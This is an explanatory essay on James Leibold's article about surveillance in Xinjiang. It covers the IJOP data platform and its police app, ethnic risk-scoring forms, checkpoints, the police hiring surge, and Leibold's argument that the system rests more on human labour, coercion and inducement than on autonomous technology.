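# James Leibold's "Surveillance in China's Xinjiang Region: Ethnic Sorting, Coercion, and Inducement"

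## What is the article, and what was happening in Xinjiang when it was written?

"Surveillance in China's Xinjiang Region: Ethnic Sorting, Coercion, and Inducement" is an article by James Leibold, a scholar of China's ethnic policy who was then at La Trobe University in Melbourne. The *Journal of Contemporary China* published it online in 2019 and in print in 2020 (volume 29, issue 121, pages 46 to 60). Leibold describes how the Chinese party-state (the Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) watches the people of Xinjiang and sorts Uyghurs by the risk they supposedly pose. He argues that this system depends more on human labour, coercion and inducement than on autonomous technology.

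Autonomous technology here means systems that gather data, judge people or trigger action without a human doing the work or deciding. Coercion means using force or threats to make people comply, for instance through searches, compulsory sampling or detention. Inducement means using rewards, such as pay, jobs, welfare or bounties for information, to get people to comply or help. Ethnic sorting means surveilling people differently according to their ethnic group, so that officials suspect Uyghurs by default.

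Leibold's emphasis on people was somewhat unusual. Human Rights Watch (2018) had reported that "big data and predictive policing" were enabling officials in Xinjiang to detain people arbitrarily, though even in that account officials do the detaining. Millward and Peterson (2020), in *China's System of Oppression in Xinjiang*, still wrote of "technologically-driven mass surveillance". Writers on the subject agree that the cameras and software exist, but disagree about how much they do without people.

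### Xinjiang and the Uyghurs

The Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region is in China's far north-west, on the border with Central Asia. Its Turkic, mostly Muslim peoples include Uyghurs, the largest group, and Kazakhs. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* puts the region's Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims at 13 million. Many Han Chinese, China's majority ethnic group, also live there.

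"Autonomous" refers to a system that China adapted from the Soviet Union, in which the state recognises ethnic minorities and grants them certain rights and preferences, at least on paper. The state also records each citizen's ethnic group on identity cards and other official documents, so an official who wants to treat Uyghurs differently can easily identify them.

By the time Xi Jinping took over the party in late 2012, influential people wanted to dismantle much of this. In *The Spectre of Insecurity*, a spring 2019 essay on the party's internment strategy, Leibold traces the argument to a late 2011 paper by the academic Hu Angang and the counter-terrorism expert Hu Lianhe. They called for a "second generation" of ethnic policies that would play down minority identity and fuse the population into one nation. Moderate officials objected that the change would itself cause unrest. Xi closed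 the debate in September 2014 by endorsing the existing system in name while asking for less emphasis on diversity.

### From the Urumqi riots to the camps

In July 2009, ethnic rioting broke out in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. By Leibold's account, its scale shocked the leadership and exposed how lax security in the region had been. In April 2010, the party replaced Xinjiang's long-serving party secretary, Wang Lequan, with Zhang Chunxian. (Party secretary is a Chinese region's top post, above the head of government.) Zhang promised fast economic growth alongside "stability maintenance", the party's term for preventing and suppressing unrest. He brought special police units into the cities and stationed at least one uniformed officer in every village.

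Leibold writes that Uyghur resistance increased as the party pushed further into Uyghur society. We can't tell from the sequence alone which caused the other. During Xi's first two years, militants carried out scores of mostly uncoordinated attacks on police and government offices. In October 2013, a Uyghur man drove a car loaded with petrol along the Gate of Heavenly Peace in Beijing, killing two civilians and injuring forty. Further attacks followed in Urumqi and in Kunming, in China's south-west. Leibold writes that Xi declared a nationwide anti-terror campaign in April 2014. According to the Newlines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China*, Zhang announced the "People's War on Terror" in May.

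In February 2014, Zhang announced that 200,000 party officials would rotate through Xinjiang's villages over three years. They were to visit every household, collect intelligence and pick out people with "extremist" leanings, and Zhang wanted coverage with "no blank spaces". This measure is important to the later argument about technology because it sent officials door to door for information before the police had the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the system that pools data on residents and flags people for investigation.

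Re-education at this stage was small in scale and mostly did not involve custody. According to local reports cited by Leibold, officials in Turpan identified 3,152 people at risk and declared 3,087 of them transformed by August 2014. Officials in Yining county earmarked 2,435 people and claimed success with nearly 2,400 by the end of that year. These groups made up about 1 percent of the local Uyghur population. Other estimates of the problem were far higher. The party secretary of Xinjiang's justice department said in early 2015 that extremism had infected 30 percent of people in southern villages, and a sociologist in Urumqi put the share at 20 percent a year later. In September 2015, attackers killed fifty Han miners in Aksu prefecture.

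Chen Quanguo replaced Zhang in August 2016, after five years running Tibet. He declared stability the single goal of every official and institution. He had thousands of small "convenience police stations" set up on city corners and sent over a million officials to "befriend" minority families in remote villages. On 14 February 2017 three Uyghurs killed five civilians with knives near Hotan. The regional justice department then ordered re-education centres throughout southern Xinjiang, and by March and April officials were sending thousands of people to them. Smith Finley (2019), in *Securitization, insecurity and conflict in contemporary Xinjiang*, also dates the mass internment from early 2017.

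Leibold reports that local officials apparently received quotas and lists of signs of extremism, which included abstaining from alcohol, growing a beard, wearing a headscarf and buying dumbbells for no apparent reason. He cites researcher Adrian Zenz's estimate that the camps held about a million people, more than 10 percent of adult Uyghurs, in up to 1,200 facilities. In a piece for Harvard's Belfer Center, political scientist Sheena Greitens gives a reported range of one to three million. All of these figures come from outside the government, and the wide range reflects how little outsiders could count directly.

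### The government's justification

Chinese officials present the whole programme as prevention. As the Newlines Institute's *The Evolution of China’s ‘Preventive Counterterrorism’ in Xinjiang* summarises it, the state detects early signs of radicalisation and educates people before they commit attacks. For over a year officials said almost nothing about the camps. On 13 August 2018, Hu Lianhe, by then a senior party official for Xinjiang, told a United Nations committee that they were vocational training centres, where people influenced by extremism learned job skills and law so that they could return to society. In October Shöhrat Zakir, the chairman of Xinjiang's government, told the state news agency Xinhua that terrorist attacks had ceased and crime had fallen, and offered this as proof that the policy worked.

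This case is partly sound, since the attacks killed civilians and a government has a duty to stop them. But the list of signs covers much more than violence or planning it, and one would expect attacks to fall whether the authorities had detained future attackers or simply locked up a tenth of the adults. Leibold adds that detention without legal process breaks both Chinese and international law, and that Xinjiang changed its regulation on extremism to authorise the centres only after they were running. Officials have also described an aim wider than public safety. Michael Clarke, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2021), quotes a Xinjiang government spokesman who said in May 2021 that re-education was needed to turn Uyghurs from "ghosts" into "humans".

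### Leibold and his earlier essay

Leibold studied nationalism before he turned to surveillance. According to his profile at Shiv Nadar University, where he is now a non-resident fellow, he received a doctorate in modern Chinese history from the University of Southern California in 2003, joined La Trobe in 2006 and became emeritus there in 2026. His first book, published in 2007, was about how Chinese nationalists dealt with the peoples of the old imperial frontier. He wrote a study of police recruitment in Xinjiang with Zenz, and he and Roche returned to the subject in *State Racism and Surveillance in Xinjiang (People's Republic of China)* (2022), this time using leaked police files from Urumqi.

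He also co-wrote a series of reports for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, on forced labour, the destruction of mosques and shrines, falling birth rates and the governing of Xinjiang. He directed the project behind these reports, which received a US$1,054,505 grant from the US State Department. The institute's critics, including the Chinese government, treat American money as a reason to distrust its findings. The grant ran from 2020 to 2022, so it cannot have paid for the 2019 article, although Leibold had advised a Pentagon study group in 2018. The objection is stronger for the ASPI reports, but they rest largely on open sources that readers can check.

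Leibold gives the motive for the system the article describes in *The Spectre of Insecurity*, where he argues that "irrational fears of instability and dismemberment" drive the party. He borrows the idea of a "phantom of instability" from the sociologist Sun Liping, once Xi's doctoral supervisor. Leaders perceive a threat and respond with intensive surveillance, which creates resentment and more instability, and they take this as confirmation of the threat. Promotion rules make it worse, since officials in frontier regions advance by being tough. If this is right, surveillance in Xinjiang will tend to grow whatever the level of violence, because no amount of it could reassure the people who order it. The party also fears disloyalty among its own staff. Leibold describes purges of "two-faced" officials that hold Uyghurs to a higher standard of loyalty than Han, even though the system needs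 Uyghur officials and police to function.

It is harder to establish how exaggerated the fear was. The attacks alone do not easily explain the jump, within about three years, from re-educating about 1 percent of Uyghurs in two localities to interning perhaps a tenth of all Uyghur adults. In the Belfer Center piece, Greitens and her co-authors accept that domestic violence, the new ethnic policy and Chen's leadership all mattered, but think they do not explain why the shift came in early 2017. They add the party's belief that it had to prevent ties between Uyghurs and armed groups abroad. That belief could have been sincere and still wildly out of proportion, so the two explanations differ less than they seem to. The article's account of how surveillance works does not depend on choosing between them.

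### What anyone could know in early 2019

Researchers at that point had many documents to work from but very little access to Xinjiang. State media printed leaders' speeches. Local governments posted reports and directives online, sometimes carelessly. Leibold's source for the order to build re-education centres is a notice that one county's justice department put on a public information site. Police forces advertised jobs, and Zenz and Leibold used the advertisements to study police recruitment. Zenz (2018) presented excerpts from that study in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Procurement notices and satellite images showed the camps being built. Journalists and human rights groups had interviewed a handful of people who had been inside the camps and got out of China.

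Each kind of source leaves gaps. A job advertisement shows that a police force wanted to hire, and on what terms, but not whether anyone filled the post or how they spent the day. A purchase order for cameras doesn't show that anyone watches the footage. Local officials report to superiors who expect success, and the figures from Turpan and Yining, where officials claimed to have transformed about 98 percent of their targets, look more like an attempt to meet a quota than a measurement. Former detainees know what happened to them, but they seldom know why an officer picked them, and those who reached safety abroad may not be typical. Independent fieldwork could hardly fill these gaps. *Academic Publications*, a University of British Columbia reading list, includes a 2019 article by Caitlin Ryan and Sarah Tynen on how hard it is to do research under such state surveillance.

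The biggest gap in the evidence was how officials made decisions. Leibold can say only that Xi "likely" discussed and approved the internment plan at a meeting in February 2017, because the details remain secret. The steps that led from a piece of data to a detention are also secret. Open sources in early 2019 could show that the state was hiring people and buying machines on a very large scale, but they offered much weaker evidence of whether the people or the machines made the decisions.

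### Four claims to test

Leibold's thesis contains several claims, and evidence could support one while undermining another. His title names ethnic sorting, coercion and inducement. His contrast between human labour and autonomous technology covers both how data is collected and how verdicts are reached. These are better kept separate, since officials might collect all the data by hand and still let a computer decide.

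1. **Sorting follows ethnicity.** Officials treat Uyghurs as suspects because they are Uyghurs. It would count against this if Han residents who behaved in the same way came under the same suspicion.
2. **People gather much of the data.** Officials, police and neighbours collect it through visits, questions and checks. Evidence that cameras, phones and existing databases supply nearly everything the police use would tell against the claim.
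3. **People make the decisions that matter.** Someone with discretion chooses whom to investigate, detain or release. If officers merely carry out what the software flags, the claim fails, even with an officer's signature on every form.
4. **Coercion and inducement secure compliance.** Residents submit, and many of them help, because of what the state can do to them or give them. The claim would be in trouble if most cooperated out of conviction, or if the technology worked so well that their cooperation hardly mattered.

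## How does the system collect data and sort people into risk categories?

Officials need data on residents to sort them as Leibold describes. In *Inside Xinjiang*, a later essay that draws on leaked police files, Roche and Leibold argue that officials mark and monitor Uyghurs differently from the Han majority and use what they learn to decide whom to trust. Journalists, rights groups and an anthropologist have documented many of the steps in this process.

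Suppose a 40-year-old Uyghur woman called Gulnar lives in Urumqi and has never broken a law. She is out of work, holds a passport, prays every day and has a sister in Turkey.

### What officials collect

Gulnar would meet the system most often at checkpoints. In *Navigating Xinjiang's security checkpoints*, the anthropologist Darren Byler reports that in some areas he could not walk more than a couple of hundred metres without reaching one. At a police station in Turpan, an officer used a phone app to match a scan of Byler's face to his passport photo. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs Left Waiting While Han Chinese Bypass Checkpoints in Xinjiang’s Hotan City* reports that on the roads into Hotan in 2017, Uyghur drivers had to get out, put their identity cards into a reader and walk through a body scanner.

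Unlike those checks, the "data doors" that Human Rights Watch describes at some checkpoints may collect data without travellers knowing. These machines record identifying numbers from every phone that passes through, so the police can recognise the phone later.

Officers also inspect phones by hand. Byler saw them ask young Uyghurs for their passwords, check that the phone's registration matched the owner's ID, and look for alerts from Clean Net Guard (*Jingwang Weishi*), an app that Uyghurs had to install. The app scans what the phone stores and sends for material the authorities consider extremist or separatist. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said police plugged his iPhone into a device and returned it five minutes later. He never learned what they were searching for. People did not know which apps or files were unlawful, and many stopped discussing anything substantial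 with their families or neighbours.

The system also collects data without anyone stopping Gulnar. Amnesty International's *Like we were enemies in a war* describes cameras on street corners and lamp posts, many with facial recognition. "Wi-Fi sniffers" log nearby phones and computers. Since July 2016, petrol stations have read number plates and made drivers swipe their ID cards before filling up.

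Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) reported that the authorities were also collecting DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65. Before that, only passport applicants had to give biometrics, which for them included a voice sample. Radio Free Asia's *China Collecting DNA From All Uyghurs in Xinjiang* notes that "focus personnel", meaning people the authorities consider a threat to the regime's stability, had to comply at any age, as did their relatives. Dyer's *Police in Xinjiang province gather biometric data under guise of health programme* (2017) describes how the authorities used a public health scheme called "Physicals for All" to collect the data. Dyer and Radio Free Asia both relay Human Rights Watch's findings, so the three reports amount to one source.

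In separate testimony, the Uyghur poet Tahir Hamut Izgil, who fled in 2017, recalled giving blood, fingerprints and a face scan at a police station where a long line of Uyghurs waited to do the same. Officially, the collection drive also covered Han residents, so the drive alone is weak evidence of ethnic sorting. However, Human Rights Watch reports that work with a Yale geneticist had enabled China's Ministry of Public Security to identify Uyghurs from their DNA.

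### The IJOP and its police app

The IJOP links these records through each person's national ID number. It also takes in data on parcel deliveries and electricity use and can send warnings back to checkpoints in real time. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the system. Another CETC company developed the phone app that officials use to submit information and receive instructions.

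Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of this app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it by taking the program apart to see what data it handles and how. They examined a version from November 2017. In Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), the researcher Maya Wang recalls that the technical experts couldn't read Chinese and she couldn't read code. Literal translation did not always help. The code referred to "followers of Six Lines", and an informant in Xinjiang had to explain that the lines were religious scholars whom the authorities considered threatening.

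The team had no password, so it never logged in or connected to the IJOP's servers. It reconstructed many of the app's screens and read the source code for others. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots. The screens and code are good evidence of the questions officials had to answer and the alerts they could receive, but they can't show how often any alert appeared or how the central system produced it.

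If an official visited Gulnar at home, the official would first have to choose that setting from a menu in the app, where the other options included the street, a "political education" camp and registration for travel abroad. The official would then enter details such as her height, blood type and political affiliation. Further screens have fields for her car, bank account, relatives, religious status and activities abroad. Officials may also have to record whether she uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship.

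In some settings, the official must also indicate whether the person belongs to one of 36 "person types", such as people who made the pilgrimage to Mecca without authorisation. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy* lists others, including people who have stopped using smartphones, avoid using their front doors, don't socialise with neighbours, or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

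The IJOP also sends officials on "investigative missions". Most of the triggers are ordinary events:

- Someone other than a car's registered owner buys petrol for it.
- A phone, ID card or vehicle goes "off-grid", meaning that the system loses track of it.
- A person uses an unusual amount of electricity.
- Someone stays abroad "too long".
- A relative opens a new phone account.

If Gulnar filled up her brother's car, an officer might have to find out why she was driving it. For an electricity alert, the officer picks an explanation such as renovation or new appliances from a menu, then decides whether the police should investigate further.

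Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appears to follow simple rules of the form "if a, then b", although CETC had announced a program that would use data on everyday behaviour to predict terrorism. The petrol alert, for instance, only checks whether the ID of the person at the pump matches the name of the car's owner, without estimating how likely the driver is to commit an attack.

The electricity alert is harder to classify because an officer could see the same message whether it came from a fixed threshold or a statistical model of normal consumption. Human Rights Watch therefore left open how far the central system used big data analysis. The team couldn't determine this from the app alone, since any such analysis would run on servers they never reached.

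The app has a function for comparing a face with an ID photo. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used facial recognition from the Chinese company Face++, but later found that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and did not work. The incorrect claim has been widely repeated, including in a summary by the digital rights group EFF.

### Scoring a resident

A neighbourhood committee in Urumqi also used a method that needed no computer. Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs’ Security Risk* describes a form that the committee circulated in July 2017, grading 13 residents. Each started with 100 points and lost 10 for every one of these traits that applied:

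- being between 15 and 55 years old
- being Uyghur
- being unemployed
- having a passport
- praying daily
- having religious knowledge
- having visited one of 26 flagged countries
- having returned late to China
- having an association with a foreign country
- having children who are home-schooled

A score of 80 or more meant "safe", 50 to 70 meant "average" and anything below 50 meant "unsafe". A district official confirmed that the committee had prepared the document and that his office had stamped it.

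Izgil brought out a second form with the same ten deductions and the same bands. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Population Data Collection Forms*, part of an archive at the University of British Columbia, translates the form's three labels as trustworthy, ordinary (or normal) and untrustworthy. Since the two forms came out separately, the scoring was probably not one committee's invention. But both come from Urumqi, so they don't show that officials across the region used the same scoring.

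Gulnar loses points for six of the ten traits. The last column scores a person identical to her in everything except ethnicity.

| Trait | Gulnar | Same person, not Uyghur |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting score | 100 | 100 |
| Aged 15 to 55 | −10 | −10 |
| Unemployed | −10 | −10 |
| Has a passport | −10 | −10 |
| Prays daily | −10 | −10 |
| Foreign association (sister in Turkey) | −10 | −10 |
| Uyghur | −10 | 0 |
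| **Final score** | **40** | **50** |
| **Category** | **Untrustworthy** | **Normal** |

Ethnicity alone moves her from normal to untrustworthy. Being Uyghur always lowers a person's score by ten points, but it changes the category only for someone with exactly two of the other traits, who drops from 80 to 70, or exactly five, who drops from 50 to 40.

On the Urumqi list, Misir Emet, aged 29, scored 70 and was rated "average" after losing points for age, unemployment and being Uyghur. Without the deduction for being Uyghur, the score would have been 80, or "safe". Ibrahim Ismail, aged 85, scored 50 and would still have been "average" at 60 without that deduction. The other eleven residents were all rated "safe", although each lost points for being Uyghur. Nobody on the list was rated "unsafe".

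The ten points for ethnicity probably understate its role, because some of the other traits, such as daily prayer, are much more common among Muslims than among Han residents. It is also unclear whether the committee scored any Han residents, including Gulnar's neighbour. The form's title refers to non-Han residents, and the copy that Radio Free Asia obtained lists only Uyghurs.

### What the categories meant

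The Xinjiang Documentation Project describes the score as crucial to decisions about detention and reports that people labelled untrustworthy had a high risk of being sent to the camps. But a high risk does not mean that detention was automatic, and the way the score was calculated does not show who made the decision. Officials also entered information from the population form into the IJOP, which assigned each person a threat level. The form recorded whether someone was already an IJOP target or a relative of one, so suspicion in one record could carry over into the other.

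Human Rights Watch found that some people were not allowed to leave China, some were not allowed to leave the area where they had registered as residents, and others had to stay out of public places or remain at home. When the system recognised a listed person at a checkpoint, the app could instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

A former resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after leaving a police detention centre. Then an orange alarm went off as Alim entered a shopping mall. Police said they updated the list every day and advised Alim to stay away from public places. Another former detainee, Nur, reported that relatives' ID cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since Nur's detention. These accounts show that police restricted people by list, but they don't link any particular restriction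 to a particular score.

The effect on work is less well documented. A person who can't leave the registered area can't take a job elsewhere, and unemployment takes ten points off a person's score, so a travel restriction that left someone unemployed could also lower their score. Human Rights Watch suggests that the graded controls served an economic purpose by letting most workers move to where employers needed them, while the police held back those they distrusted.

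The authorities could detain people for minor acts. Police found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who travelled regularly between Xinjiang and another country. His wife, Inzhu, sent a receipt to prove that the phone had come with the app installed, but the authorities took him to a camp soon afterwards. In another case, they detained a mother and son after she used his ID card to buy a SIM card and called her daughter, Aylin. Allegra Lab's *Totalizing Infrastructures* adds that officials often cited past activities that had not been crimes at the time. Gulnar could not remove an old trip or phone call from her record by changing her behaviour now.

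Officials later used the labels for purposes even further from preventing violence. In June 2020, a county in northern Xinjiang directed staff to classify married women of childbearing age as "trustworthy" if they had adopted long-term birth control, according to *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*.

### Ethnic sorting and social sorting

In surveillance studies, "social sorting" means using personal data to put people into categories and then treating those categories differently. A bank does this when it uses a credit score to decide who gets a loan. The China Story's *'Round the Clock, Three Dimensional Control'* applies the idea to Xinjiang, where the authorities identify groups as prone to "distorted religious views" and attach penalties to each category. The points form fits this description well because officials record a person's traits, add up the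 points, assign a label and act on it.

Ethnic sorting differs because the most important category, ethnicity, is set before officials examine anything a person has done, and it affects how much they examine. At Turpan's high-speed rail station, Byler watched a Uyghur officer scan faces and direct "native" people into two long queues for ID checks, while others left through a gate without being checked. People who walked confidently past the officer sometimes passed as Han. In a week of going through dozens of checkpoints, Byler did not see a single Han person produce an ID. Human Rights Watch published a photograph from Turpan with a similar observation in its caption, but Byler took the photograph, so it is not independent evidence.

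Radio Free Asia reported that a checkpoint in Hotan separated drivers by ethnicity. When a Uyghur businessman drove into the shorter queue, two policemen ran towards him, shouting at him to stop. Han drivers could use this "green lane" without any checks. A Hotan police officer confirmed the arrangement and added that Uyghurs could use the lane only if they worked in law enforcement. Treatment varied, however. The businessman found no such separation at road checkpoints when he returned to Kashgar, and leaked Urumqi police reports in the Xinjiang Documentation Project include complaints from Han residents about the inconvenience of checkpoints and phone checks.

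The system's purpose also differs from that of a bank, which wants to predict who will repay and has no particular wish to change the borrower. Michael Clarke argues in the UTS piece that surveillance in Xinjiang serves a larger attempt to remake Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims into pliable citizens. Roche and Leibold argue that police target people not only for a fixed ethnic label but also for other social characteristics and for the threat they supposedly pose to collective life.

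Researchers differ on the IJOP's role in ethnic sorting. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) states that the system explicitly targets Uyghurs, and cites "Uyghur detection" algorithms connected to the cameras that feed it. Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP app flagged some peaceful religious activities, but that most of the other behaviour it flagged as suspicious had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. Human Rights Watch concluded that the IJOP collects data on everyone in Xinjiang.

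Both descriptions can be right. A rule against WhatsApp is neutrally worded, but if officers mainly inspect Uyghurs' phones, they will mainly find it on Uyghurs' phones. The petrol and electricity alerts are a better test of Leibold's claim because they draw on records that cover Han residents too. A Han man who filled up his brother's car could trigger the same alert as Gulnar, but the app's code can't show whether an officer would treat the two alike.

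## Why does Leibold put people, coercion and inducement ahead of technology?

Leibold argues that most of the surveillance system depends on people. For example, an IJOP alert about electricity use achieves nothing until an official follows it up.

Leibold argues that cameras and software help with surveillance but can't easily record some of what the party-state wants to know, such as whether a family prays at home or resents a relative's arrest. The state therefore needs many people to ask and watch. Most residents would rather not cooperate, and many of the watchers would rather not do the work, so the state threatens and pays both groups.

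Much of the evidence on labour comes from Zenz and Leibold's *Securitizing Xinjiang* (2019), a study of police recruitment. Excerpts in Zenz's testimony show that it concluded officials had overstated what digital policing could do, and that surveillance was "still in many ways reliant on large-scale human resource recruitment". Zenz and Leibold had earlier emphasised technology more. In *Chen Quanguo*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in September 2017, they wrote that linking cameras to police databases could achieve "enhanced, even automated surveillance".

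### Police and convenience police stations

Zenz and Leibold counted 100,680 security-related posts advertised in Chen Quanguo's first twelve months, compared with 64,505 in the decade before. About 86 percent were for assistant police, who work on contract and usually need only a middle or high school education.

Most of these recruits were meant for the convenience police stations. The government had built or renovated an estimated 7,300 of them by March 2017, and in dense parts of Kashgar and Urumqi there was one every 300 to 500 metres. Each station had a quota of six to thirty staff. In Hotan prefecture, six officers shared a station, working 12-hour shifts in groups of three.

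Assistant police patrolled, ran checkpoints, watched camera feeds and searched phones. A card reader can check an ID, but a person has to make a driver get out of the car or a teenager unlock a phone. Cameras also needed people to monitor them. By 2016, Urumqi had more than 160,000 cameras and 1,000 people monitoring them around the clock. If those people worked in three equal shifts, each had about 480 cameras to watch. Nobody can watch that many, so either software selected what they saw or most of the footage went unwatched until someone had a reason to look.

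The authorities filled an average of 63 percent of these posts in a sample of twelve assistant police intakes from 2017. Zenz and Leibold assumed that 75 percent of all police posts advertised since 2008 were filled. That gave them about 113,000 police, or 478 per 100,000 residents, compared with an estimated 212 in China as a whole. Even at 63 percent, Xinjiang would have had roughly twice the national rate.

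The hiring in 2016 and 2017 was less concentrated in Uyghur areas than one might expect. Only 35.5 percent of advertised security posts were for areas where Uyghurs made up at least 40 percent of the population. In 2012, 71 percent of the posts at small neighbourhood and village police stations were for such areas. Where the state sent its new police therefore can't by itself explain why Uyghurs and Han were treated differently at checkpoints.

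### Grids, neighbours and committees

Under grid management, officials also divided towns into much smaller units, each with named staff who watch and report on its households. Urumqi's authorities split the city's 875 communities into 6,281 grids, and an estimated 86,000 people worked on them, or about 14 per grid. The workers included police officers as well as volunteers in red armbands, so the figure overlaps with the police count.

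Qu's *Extending Grassroots Power and Mobilizing the People* draws on Chinese studies and fieldwork to describe what these people do. Grid leaders gather information with the police, arrange patrols and evaluate the leaders of "ten-family joint defence" groups, each made up of ten neighbouring households or shops. Members patrol, keep riot shields and sticks to hand, and practise fighting terrorists every afternoon under a policeman's guidance. Each group's leader often visits the other nine households to look for anything "abnormal" and cultivates informants who report on residents and public opinion. Neighbours may know things a camera might miss, such as that the stranger at someone's door is a cousin who has just come back from abroad.

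None of this requires a computer. Qu compares the groups to *baojia*, a Ming dynasty system that also organised families in tens. *Baojia* punished all ten families when one broke the law, but Qu found no evidence of collective punishment in the modern version.

The neighbourhood committee, nominally a voluntary body that provides services, supervises much of this work. The Strategist's *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (2021) describes how officials from one Urumqi committee visited the family of a detained 18-year-old six times in a single week, partly to check whether the relatives were emotionally stable. The example comes from a 2021 ASPI report that Leibold co-wrote. Committee officials, police and visiting teams met every morning to assign home visits and every evening to decide what to do about the results, according to a summary of the report in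 Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang*.

### Officials in Uyghur homes

The visiting teams came from outside the neighbourhood. *Violent Paternalism* (Byler, 2018) describes three waves. The first was Zhang Chunxian's village campaign, which began in 2014. In 2016 the party sent another 110,000 civil servants, who focused on families whose relatives the police had imprisoned or killed. From 2017 it assigned more than a million people to a series of week-long stays with Muslim "relatives". The state newspaper *Global Times* claimed in November 2018 that 1.1 million civil servants had made 49 million visits, or about 45 each.

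Visitors noted whether their hosts greeted a neighbour in Arabic or kept a Quran. Unlike a camera, they could also test their hosts. A visitor might offer a beer, hold out a hand to someone of the opposite sex and watch for a flinch, or bring minced meat for dumplings and wait to see whether anyone asked what animal it came from. If the adults' answers seemed incomplete, the visitor was supposed to question the children. Visitors then entered the results in online forms and recommended who should stay at home and who should go to a camp.

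The information these visitors gathered may not have been very good. Uyghurs told Byler that they would act friendly towards a visitor because they were terrified of what the visitor might report. Visitors may therefore have recorded frightened households as cheerful and secular.

A manual from Kashgar told visitors to warn their hosts that the authorities had monitored all the family's internet and phone communication, so lying was pointless. The warning could work whether or not it was true, because fear of the technology made people more likely to answer an official's questions.

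### Threats and rewards

People at almost every level of this system had something to gain by cooperating and something to lose by refusing.

| Who | Reward | Threat or pressure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant police | 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, plus social insurance | Lower bonuses for missing targets; reportedly a camp for trying to resign | Jamestown Foundation; Zenz |
| Grid leaders | Chance of promotion with a five-star rating | Warning or dismissal with two stars or fewer | Qu |
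| Leaders of ten-family groups | Hundreds of yuan | Evaluation by the grid leader | Qu |
| Visiting civil servants | Promotion after the posting | Losing their job if they refused | Byler |
| Host families | About US$7.70 for at least some stays; gifts such as rice and oil | A recommendation to send them to a camp | Byler |

The police jobs are the best-documented inducement. Assistant police earned an average of about 4,700 yuan a month in 2017, or 56,400 a year. That was five times Kashgar prefecture's disposable income per person in 2016, although the comparison makes the pay look better than it was, because income per person also counts children and others who earn nothing. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar, 83.2 percent of those hired were Uyghurs. Zenz and Leibold warn that this sample is not representative, but visitors and local informants also reported that minorities were filling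 many of the new posts in the south.

Besides pay, a police job offered Uyghur villagers a way to move to a city, where they could not easily get permission to live or work. Some recruits also hoped that the job would protect them from persecution. Once they had joined, they could not freely leave. An assistant policeman in Kizilsu, a prefecture in the south-west, wrote on a legal advice website that his superior had threatened to send him to a camp if he resigned. Several other sources told Zenz and Leibold of similar threats, though nobody knows how common they were.

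In this example, inducement and coercion are hard to separate. The state had made ordinary life so restricted that joining the police looked like an escape, then used the camps to stop recruits from quitting. Zenz and Leibold argue that the jobs themselves were also meant to maintain stability, since they employed the poor rural Uyghurs whom the party most feared.

Payments for informing are much less clear. Qu reports that ordinary members of ten-family groups are paid nothing and that most have to buy their own equipment. None of these studies gives an amount paid for a tip. Welfare also came with supervision. Under the Kashgar manual, visitors had to help villagers out of poverty and report anyone who resisted "poverty-alleviation activities".

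Some people took part because they believed in the campaign. Byler interviewed ten Han visitors, or friends and relatives of visitors. The six who had moved to Xinjiang in the past two decades took pride in the work, and one compared the camps to rehabilitation for drug users. The four who had grown up there had reservations, and two of them said that they or their friends would have lost their jobs if they had refused. Ten people are too few to show how common either attitude was, but the interviews suggest that conviction mattered as well as coercion and inducement, at least among the Han who did the watching.

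### How well did the technology work?

The state might have needed fewer people if the technology had worked as well as its sellers promised. For ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. They found that central and local governments throughout China were buying surveillance equipment on an unprecedented scale, but judged the coordination of these systems "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain.

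This supports Leibold only up to a point. The study covers the whole country, and Xinjiang had built the IJOP to pool data that other places kept apart. Poor coordination between two coastal provinces, for example, is weak evidence of how well a checkpoint in Hotan could use records from Urumqi.

In Human Rights Watch's *Data Leviathan* (2019), Kenneth Roth, then the organization's head, and Maya Wang, who worked on the app study, give evidence closer to Xinjiang. They report that researchers developing China's surveillance systems complained that frontline officers lacked the motivation to collect data accurately and that products from different companies were not fully compatible. They conclude that many systems "do not yet work as intended".

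They also describe how much human work the IJOP required. Officers had to fill in eleven pages of information, and the app scored how well each officer did these tasks and showed the score to supervisors. EFF likewise concluded that the IJOP needed "a massive amount of manual labor" for data entry. The state was using software to make its staff work harder rather than to replace them.

### Reception and rival accounts

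Few scholars have responded to Leibold's article directly, and later works mostly cite it in passing as background on how surveillance in Xinjiang operates. Zenz and Leibold cite it in their recruitment study, but a self-citation doesn't show how others received it. It is more useful to ask whether people who studied the same system, or China's surveillance more widely, reached the same conclusion.

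Kam and Clarke (2021) take a view close to Leibold's in *Securitization, Surveillance and 'De-extremization' in Xinjiang*. They argue that technology now "complements" face-to-face surveillance and the mass mobilisation of the Maoist era, but they place more emphasis than Leibold on how much the combination has increased the state's control.

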